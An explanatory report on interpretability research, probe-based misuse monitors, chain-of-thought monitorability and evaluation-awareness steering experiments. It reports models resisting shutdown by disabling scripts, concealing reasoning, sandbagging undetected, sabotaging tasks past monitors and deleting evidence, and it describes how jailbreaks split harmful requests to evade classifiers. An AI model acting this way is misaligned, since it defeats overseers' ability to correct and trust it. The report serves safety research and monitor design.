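The team now starts from a goal, which it calls a North Star, that would help prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work). Researchers then choose a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards the goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal. Finding a hidden objective in an auditing game can meet this criterion, but lowering reconstruction error does not.

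The other criterion is comparative advantage, meaning that interpretability researchers should choose problems where they have useful skills that other safety researchers lack. Evaluation awareness is one such problem, because the obvious alternative to interpretability, more realistic test data, is hard to produce when models can recognise text written by other models. Monitoring deployed models for misuse with probes that need little compute is another. But once researchers have chosen a problem, they should try the simplest methods first, whether or not these use model internals.

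The team followed its own advice when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it was told that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Elaborate white-box methods would have required a lot of resources on such a large model, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They then changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model always complied. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

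Researchers who use proxy tasks can optimise for the proxy and lose sight of the goal. The statement gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes that it should lie. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, argues that interpretability takes extra work because it uses a model's internals, yet is compared with black-box methods that don't, so the research that survives is whatever performs best in that comparison, which may not be what produced understanding.

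Google DeepMind's team argues that a proxy task can test understanding directly. Someone who claims to know why a model misbehaves should be able to predict which small change to the prompt will stop it. This argument is strong where an explanation has consequences that researchers can test now, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their prompt edits, but weaker for basic research whose benefits depend on later discoveries. A reader of the team's statement objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The team concedes that undirected work may produce the most important breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. It still expects the field to do too much of this work, because many researchers find it the most appealing.

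### Anthropic's goal for 2027 and its new priorities

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set the company the more ambitious goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the tool he hoped for to a brain scan. A developer would scan a model for tendencies to deceive or seek power, train it to correct any problems found, and scan it again. Amodei wanted this soon because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

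The target was tight even by Amodei's own estimates. In the same essay, he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, researchers had found about 3% of the concepts. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. Later that year, Google DeepMind's team argued instead that more interpretability researchers should turn to practical problems.

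*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted substantially over the previous year towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's main programme had previously been to break networks into interpretable components and explain how these interact to produce behaviour, with full understanding as the eventual aim.

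One reason for the change is concern about whether models can be monitored through their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. A second reason is that models have done things that need explaining, including carrying out cyber exploits against real systems and trying to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what the model was computing when it acted and which parts of the context led to its decision. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

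These are good reasons to want better white-box tools, but weaker evidence that the tools will be good enough. Activations do not become easier to read when the chain of thought is less informative, nor do the natural language autoencoder's false statements become easier to catch.

The new near-term aims are also narrower than the goal of a general scan for most problems by 2027. Monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words covers one class of problem, and finding the root cause of an unwanted behaviour usually begins after someone has noticed it. The auditing results so far do not suggest that a general scan is close.

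Basic research continues alongside the applied work, with more attention to how models think and how they generalise from training. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) was still reporting new work on sparse autoencoders in June. In the October update, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a linear map that reads out the concepts represented in a model's middle layers. The original averages a model's gradients over many positions in a text, some of them very noisy. The new version groups similar activations, fits a map to each group and learns to discard the groups that give poor readings. In tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Although this is basic research, it could plausibly improve a monitor within a year or two.

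The two companies also differ in method. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's group of five people at Anthropic explores freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Researchers on one project he supervised began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" in a chat model is, and worked for a month or two without a definite goal before they found a direction in the activations that might help models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round their safeguards). Google DeepMind recommends a limit of about two weeks for such exploration. Its team accepts that Lindsey's group can explore more freely, partly because the group is among the first to examine the internals of new frontier models, where much is left to discover.

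### Is full understanding still worth pursuing?

Nanda himself once hoped to understand models fully. He now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him on the podcast *80,000 Hours*. The argument for that vision is that a deceptive model can produce whatever answers its overseers want, but faking its internal computations should be much harder, so safety must ultimately rest on reading them. Nanda agrees that behaviour can be faked but rejects the conclusion. He argues that superposition and the errors of existing tools make internal evidence unreliable too, even if the model is not deceptive. People who dismiss behavioural tests because they are fallible would have to dismiss interpretability for the same reason.

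He expects neither kind of method to provide highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people without a major breakthrough. He still wants interpretability to be one of the methods used, because its mistakes may differ from those of the others. A probe might catch a deception that a reader of the chain of thought misses, even if the probe is less accurate on average. Interpretability can also help with the powerful but less extreme systems that would come first.

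The best reply to Nanda is that he is forecasting the future of a young field from its present tools. He admits that the forecast is uncertain and that he cannot predict what large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research would achieve. Amodei's bet could therefore still succeed, although Nanda's uncertainty is not evidence that it will.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a more fundamental objection in their 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that large models are complex systems, whose behaviour cannot be reduced to a short account of parts and their interactions. Just as weather forecasters study fronts and pressure systems rather than individual molecules, they argue, AI researchers should start with high-level patterns. They favour methods that find and control a model's representation of a broad concept such as honesty without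 first explaining every component.

Complexity does not rule out partial explanations. Google DeepMind's team suspects that networks have some structure that people can understand, which accounts for the main influences on their behaviour, along with many messy rules of thumb that each have a small effect. Researchers have succeeded in explaining the structure but have made little progress on the rules of thumb. If this is right, Hendrycks and Hiscott have a strong case against promising complete explanations but a weaker one against looking for mechanisms at all. The methods they prefer also resemble the steering and probing that pragmatic researchers already use.

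The newest argument for continuing comes from Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. In October 2026 he claimed that researchers had misread much of the evidence for superposition. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* recounts one of the classic examples, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata looked at the images again and decided that the neuron detected a V shape. He also describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He argues that neurons mostly group related things, and that the things seem unrelated when observers have missed the connection.

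In his preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the two directions in which a neuron can respond) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. He also argues that size helps, because larger models have more specialised neurons and each explanation constrains those around it. Mapping a whole network might therefore be easier than isolating "deception", which probably consists of many smaller parts that a single steering vector would blur together. This argument responds directly to Hendrycks and Hiscott.

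If Cammarata is right, the benefits could be large. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines developers switching off the parts of a model that produce cheating, and using the equivalent of a near-perfect brain scan to supervise deployed models. But it warns that he may be wrong about the finding or about what it means. Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but some of the reaction to it is overblown. He notes that the 90% figure is not directly comparable with an earlier estimate of 1.7%.

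Even a good label for a neuron is evidence only that a concept is present in the model. It doesn't explain how thousands of such neurons combine to produce an answer. People who are determined to find one idea behind a neuron's varied responses will often find one, so labels need to predict responses to new text before anyone relies on them.

### Who works on what

Companies, philanthropists and government agencies pay for interpretability research, but published figures show only roughly how they divide the money. Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says tens of millions of dollars followed the early success of sparse autoencoders.

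*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse engineering and 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. At the midpoints, the pragmatic group makes up a little under a quarter of the two combined. The categories are loose, since Lee Sharkey is listed as an example for both, and the figures predate Anthropic's announcement. The estimates are consistent with Google DeepMind's impression that most of the field had not adopted its approach, though the team says it finds this hard to judge. Barez and colleagues divide the field into six orientations, including pragmatic interpretability, ambitious interpretability, studying how models learn, and automating the research itself.

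The number of posts a lab publishes is an even poorer guide to spending, because a post may take a week's work or a year's. Anthropic's *Research* index lists 35 posts on interpretability, 50 on alignment and 39 by the team that stress-tests its models for dangerous capabilities.

Recent commercial interest has gone to ambitious interpretability research. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. An acquisition could give Goodfire more computing power and access to frontier models, but might leave outsiders with less access to its tools. Goodfire is also one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's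 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and a possible acquisition gives it a reason to assess OpenAI favourably.

### When to move the money

A funder choosing between these programmes needs to know what the next million dollars would add, which can differ greatly from what the average million has achieved. Early investment in sparse autoencoders may have been worthwhile even if funding another large team would not be. Google DeepMind's argument is also about marginal changes. It wants more researchers to take a pragmatic approach, but does not ask everyone to abandon reverse engineering.

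For a monitor that reads activations, the calculation is fairly simple. Let B be the existing black-box checks and W the new white-box monitor. The extra share of serious problems that W catches is

P(B misses) × P(W catches, given that B misses).

If the existing checks miss 10 of every 100 problems, a monitor that detects 40% of the missed problems catches 4. If models begin to reason more silently and the checks miss 30, the same monitor catches 12. Its value triples without any improvement in the monitor, which is the strongest form of Lindsey's argument from monitorability. But a monitor that detects 90% of all problems adds nothing if the existing checks already detect the same 90%. Nanda's point about different mistakes therefore matters more than a tool's overall accuracy. The funder should compare the gain, less the cost of false alarms, with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

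Long-term research is harder to value because it must both succeed and finish in time. Google DeepMind's team takes seriously the possibility that powerful AI will arrive within two to five years, so it particularly values work that produces results in that period. If it does arrive that soon, a ten-year programme would contribute little unless AI systems greatly accelerated it. Someone who expects slower progress should be willing to spend more on full understanding. Even a funder who expects powerful AI soon has some reason to keep a small ambitious programme going, because an experienced team would take years to build after a breakthrough.

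If other teams independently confirmed Cammarata's claims, that would justify moving money towards full understanding. They would need to arrive at similar labels for the same neurons, use them to predict the effects of interventions on new inputs, and then beat a probe that takes little compute on a task that matters for safety. Trials could support more applied work if activation monitors caught real misbehaviour that chain-of-thought monitors missed, at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

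Funders should stop funding interpretability altogether if other methods can close the same gaps for less money. The most direct competitor is work to keep the chain of thought readable, such as by not rewarding a model for hiding its reasoning during training. Nanda himself regards chain-of-thought monitoring as an easier gain than interpretability. If developers could keep the chain of thought readable, the white-box monitor in the example would again catch 4 problems in 100 instead of 12.

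## Monitors that read a model's activations in deployed products

Google and Anthropic have both run probes, the simplest interpretability tools, on real user traffic to detect misuse. Training a model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons does not work reliably enough, so developers add monitors that check requests and answers. Another language model can do the checking, but one as capable as the model it checks may double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A probe costs far less because it reads activations the model already computes.

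### From activations to a decision

To build such a probe, researchers collect requests labelled harmful or harmless, run each one through the model and save the activations from a layer near the middle. If a request has n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, the simplest probe computes

s = (1/n) Σ wᵀxⱼ + b, summed over tokens j = 1 to n.

A logistic function then turns s into a number between 0 and 1. Training leaves the monitored model unchanged and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until harmful requests score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0.

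Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but disturbs more innocent users. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates on data not used in training. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions 2. Ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, so even a small rate of false alarms affects many people. The weights reflect a judgement about whom to inconvenience, which cannot be derived from the activations.

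A probe can also pass difficult cases to a slower, more accurate classifier, an arrangement called a cascade. Google's version has two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. Anthropic's version has one threshold, and a larger classifier examines only the exchanges that score above it.

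For monitoring, it is enough to find that the information is present in the model's activations. But the probe must also work on inputs unlike its training data, and Google's researchers had trouble with this.

### Google's probes and the problem of long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard for any monitor to identify, because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The researchers trained mostly on short prompts, since training on very long ones cost 22 times as much, and tested the probes on data that differed from the training data in several ways. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories, and the harmless prompts among them averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The attack prompts had a harmful request hidden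 at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

The simple averaging probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, because averaging dilutes the signal from harmful tokens. In the formula above, 100 harmful tokens among 900,000 contribute one part in 9,000 to the average. A more flexible design, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 87.9% of the long attacks.

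One probe used the highest score anywhere in the prompt instead of the average. It missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts, because a long document can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens and any of them may score high by accident. The researchers chose a compromise that takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and then uses the highest of those averages. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, produced a probe that did about as well.

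| Test data | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless conversations about security | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
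| Long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks newly disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe largely solved the problem of long inputs without any long training examples, but it still missed many unfamiliar attacks. It missed about a quarter of those that built up over several turns, although its training data included such conversations, and more than 40% of those that another model had newly disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as the monitor, missed about half as many of each kind. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

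The probe's advantage is its price, less than one ten-thousandth of the language model's. A cascade that consulted Flash on about 8% of requests had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report beating Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges for most of these settings overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

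Google's findings informed probes that it has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. The error rates in the table come from prepared test sets and cover only what users type, so they do not measure how many attacks the deployed probes catch.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic had already built a defence without probes, its first Constitutional Classifiers. These were language models trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content, and they checked requests and answers separately. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

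*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers had learned to get past its predecessor by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. A classifier that read both together allowed less than half as many serious breaches per attempt but cost 50% more to run. The researchers eventually put a probe in front of it.

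Their probe reads activations from every layer and produces a new score as the model writes each token. This makes training awkward, because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often begins with harmless text. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that opening correctly. Cunningham and colleagues first average the raw scores over 16 tokens, giving z̄ₜ at position t, and then weight the training error at each position in proportion to

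exp(z̄ₜ / T),

where T controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. Positions that look harmless to the probe count for almost nothing, so it can give a low score to the opening and a high one later. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

The computation is tiny. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for the probe, against 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people hired to break the defences, the probe alone did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than combining two text classifiers, because the probe's scores were less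 closely correlated with the classifier's. In the final system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to the classifier, and the decision depends on

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

Anthropic ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The system needed about one fortieth of the computation of the single classifier that read both sides. In separate tests, attackers made about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. No attacker found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that reliably drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

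The paper calls the December trial a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores live traffic without affecting what users receive. Anthropic's summary calls the same month "deployment". The paper also describes the system as guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic may have later used it for blocking. Even so, the published rates are best read as results from classifying real requests, which may not have affected what users received.

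Two of the headline comparisons are also weaker than they look. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But an intermediate cascade without a probe had a rate of 0.036% in the same paper, so the probe saved computation without reducing refusals further. In the security tests, attackers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against the new system. They had found five in 569,000 attempts against the intermediate system, and at that rate 198,000 attempts would produce between one and two, so the result is consistent with the new system being no stronger.

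Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The Gemini results give this mixed support, since Google's selected probe was better than the language model at catching known jailbreaks but much worse at catching newly disguised attacks. The two companies' probes differ in design and subject, but Google's results are still a reason not to assume that reading activations makes a monitor robust.

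### A hundred harmful requests in ten million

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A probe that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 harmful requests and 99,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct, despite the probe's apparent accuracy. A developer who refused every flagged request would mostly turn away users with harmless requests.

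The probe therefore sends them to a second classifier, which keeps 95% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones. That leaves

100 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 true alarms, and
9,999,900 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

The slower classifier has processed only 1% of the traffic, and false alarms have fallen by a factor of 100, but only about 8% of the remaining alarms are correct. That may be good enough for refusing an answer, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts or contacting the police. If 1,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful, the same two layers would give 855 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so an alarm's reliability depends on how common misuse is as well as on the monitor.

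The invented rates are close to Anthropic's. In the December trial, 5.5% of traffic reached the classifier, which flagged about 0.9% of what it received, or 0.05% of all traffic. At that rate, the system would flag about 5,000 of 10 million requests. Even if 100 of those 10 million were harmful and the system caught every one, 98% of its flags would be false.

The calculation assumes that the two layers make mistakes independently, but they probably do not, since the same unusual wording may confuse both. The table shows the two extremes for a second classifier that, used alone, would catch 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones.

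| Rule | Harmful requests caught: independent errors | Harmful requests caught: shared errors | False alarms: independent errors | False alarms: shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block only if both layers flag | 85.5 | 90 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Block if either layer flags | 99.5 | 95 | 199,000 | 100,000 |

In a cascade, where both layers must flag a request, shared misses do no harm in themselves. The classifier never receives the ten harmful requests that the probe missed, so if its own five misses are among them, it flags all 90 that reach it. Shared false alarms are the greater danger. If the classifier flags every harmless request that the probe flagged, it removes none of the probe's false alarms. Measuring the classifier's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic will therefore give too low a figure, so developers should measure it on the requests that the probe sends.

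Shared misses do reduce the number of harmful requests caught when a new kind of attack makes both layers worse at once. Suppose that all 100 harmful requests use disguises like those in the Gemini tests, where the selected probe missed 42.5% and the language model 20.7%. The probe flags about 57 requests and passes them to the language model, which catches about 46, even if the two layers' errors are independent within this group of disguised requests. The total caught falls from 86 to 46 because the attackers changed their method. The same problem affects safety arguments that combine test results, since multiplying two failure rates is misleading if one trick can raise both.

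Developers can also reduce the harm from false alarms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos requires approval. When Fable's classifiers block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A wrongly flagged user therefore still gets an answer, though a weaker one. In early testing, Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic considers the protection equally robust. That figure covers the classifiers as a whole, so the reduction can't be attributed to probes specifically.

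### As written reasoning tells less

Developers use misuse monitors to look for dangerous users, but they also want to know when the model itself is misbehaving, for example by sabotaging a task or deliberately failing a test. To detect this, they have mainly read the model's chain of thought. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers signed a paper calling this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that their concern was justified.

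OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released in September, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability across answers of most lengths. The trade publication Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controllability, against 16.1% for Sol. Controllability measures how far a model can shape its written reasoning, and a high score makes that reasoning less reliable as evidence.

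OpenAI notes that most of the evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, and it found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. It thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra better behaved than Sol overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The lower count is less reassuring to the extent that the flags depended on the chain of thought, because a model that reveals less there would also receive fewer flags.

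In June 2026, Anthropic described the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Its system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in Macedonian in Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, reports stronger concealment than in earlier Claude models on several evaluations, especially when overseers could not see the model's reasoning. Anthropic still considers the absolute level of concealment low enough to support its claim that it would detect harmful actions in high-stakes situations.

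Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 says it suspects a test more often than any other recent Claude model does, and Anthropic says this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. Internal readings can pick up suspicions that the model does not voice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes how Anthropic looked for them. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how strongly the internal readings linked awareness of the test to a choice the model made. They found such a link in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

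These results increase the value of a monitor that does not depend on what a model writes. Anthropic's interpretability team cited the same concern as a reason for changing its priorities, and OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought. Yet whenever Astra uses tools for outside users, OpenAI now monitors it with a system similar to its internal one, which reads the model's full record of actions and reasoning. This is one of the largest known deployments of misalignment monitoring, and it relies partly on written reasoning, which is becoming less informative.

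### How far misalignment monitors have been tested

Activation monitors for misalignment have worked in laboratory tests, but no developer appears to have published results from deployed products comparable to those for misuse monitors. Kramár and colleagues cite earlier studies in which probes detected deceptive intent, often sooner and with less compute than classifiers that read text. Probes also exposed the sleeper-agent models, though researchers had again planted the behaviour. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can adequately handle the important failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

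Monitors for misuse are easier to validate than monitors for concealed misalignment, because an expert can usually read a request and say whether it is harmful. A label for concealed misalignment would have to describe what the model was computing when it wrote something innocent, and nobody has a reliable way to produce such labels. Researchers therefore test these monitors on models they have trained or instructed to deceive. Szablewski and colleagues' results with realistically planted quirks give reason to doubt that success on such models carries over to other models.

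Tests based on actual incidents would be more convincing. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI has begun to test its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors. The same approach would suit activation monitors, and would be most informative if the tests included incidents that readers of the chain of thought had missed.

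A misuse probe can run before a slower classifier to save money, but an activation monitor for silent misalignment should run alongside the chain-of-thought monitor, with either able to raise an alarm. If it checked only what the chain-of-thought monitor had already flagged, it would miss the cases it is meant to catch. Running both in parallel produces more false alarms, as the second row of the earlier table shows, but a developer could keep the number manageable by starting with its most powerful internal models, which handle much less traffic than a public product.

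Real incidents are rare, which limits what any such test can establish. If a monitor caught all of 20 known incidents, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence, assuming future incidents resemble past ones). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 incidents without a miss. Most of the evidence will therefore have to come from simulations, and its value will depend on how closely the simulated behaviour resembles that of a model hiding something for its own reasons.

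## Evidence from model internals in Anthropic's release assessments

Before releasing a model, a developer has to predict from tests how it will behave once deployed, and evaluation awareness makes those tests less reliable. Since 2025, Anthropic has examined the activations of its new models to find out how much less reliable, and it publishes the results in their system cards. The cards also explain how the company reached its conclusions about each model, so they give some indication of whether evidence from model internals has ever affected a release.

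### Suppressing the signs of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did extremely well on Anthropic's alignment tests. In one set of 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model an opportunity to do something unethical, it took no misaligned action. But more than 80% of its answers included a comment that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained its low deception rates.

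To find out whether the model would have behaved worse without recognising the tests, Anthropic first looked for internal patterns connected with testing. Researchers compared the finished model with a copy saved earlier in training, and listed the sparse autoencoder features whose activity on the test scenarios had grown most. Four stood out, with the labels "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". On the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so the features could not simply have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests. They found six more features by less systematic means and made four vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one of these, they took the activations after a sentence describing an AI undergoing testing and subtracted those after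 a sentence describing an AI in conversation with a user:

v = h_test − h_conversation.

The next step was to suppress each pattern in turn, by replacing the activation h at every token with

h − αv,

where α sets the strength. A small α has no effect and a large one makes the model write nonsense, so the researchers adjusted it by trial and error and discarded garbled answers. They then repeated the behavioural tests. As a control, they did the same with ten randomly chosen features, because any hard enough push on a model's activations might make it behave badly. If r_v is the rate of misaligned actions with an awareness pattern suppressed, and r_c the rate with a random one suppressed, the increase that can be put down to awareness is r_v − r_c.

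| Test set | Answers that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, ordinary model | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9%, depending on the pattern |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial-crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All 14 patterns made the model mention testing less on the honeypots, but only some led to misaligned actions, and the random features led to none. In one scenario, the model had improperly shared a company's techniques with students and could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. It normally refused to do so, but with the testing-versus-conversation vector suppressed, it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. It had not mentioned a test when refusing, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested can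 also affect behaviour. But the steered model deleted the files without the reasoning that usually comes before such actions, and Anthropic accepts that the steering may simply have impaired its thinking.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 8–9% figure. It is the highest of 14 results, and the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate the real effect. The random features were matched in strength to the other features but not to the vectors made from prompts, which varied in length. According to Google DeepMind's account, one of these prompt vectors produced the largest effect. Subtracting a fixed vector can also push a model past neutral, towards actively treating the scenario as real. The result is good evidence that these patterns can influence behaviour, but it does not estimate how often the model would misbehave with real users.

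Anthropic also checked whether the features affect behaviour without intervention. Researchers sampled ten answers to each honeypot from the earlier copy of the model, because the finished model gave too few answers that did not mention a test. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the activity of the four original features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, which suggests that they have a small influence on it.

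Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved less on the honeypots than the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. It behaved well on the financial-crime scenarios even though it seldom mentioned a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* also stresses that the results do not suggest a secretly misaligned model. Recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles, without any strategy to deceive.

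Anthropic qualified its verdict in light of these findings but did not reverse it. It released the model and described it as very likely one of the most trustworthy yet. Anthropic judged the model by comparing it with the company's earlier models, a standard that would offer little protection if those models were also unsafe. It called for more realistic tests and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release assessments.

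The problem did limit what Anthropic reported about its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, Anthropic said it left out the full results of three families of misalignment scenarios because Haiku had recognised so many of them as tests. In that case, Anthropic inferred high unspoken awareness of being tested from what the model wrote and the similarity of the scenarios.

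### A better-controlled test of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes a more careful version of the experiment. The researchers now derived the control vectors from contrasting sentences too, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. They scaled all the vectors in the same way and suppressed them at a tenth of the length of a typical activation in the middle of the model, which was roughly the strongest setting that kept strange outputs rare.

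Two of the four awareness vectors used prompts from work by Tim Hua and colleagues, who had trained models to act differently during evaluations. Researchers testing a steering method on those models therefore know what difference to look for. They have no such known difference to check against in Claude.

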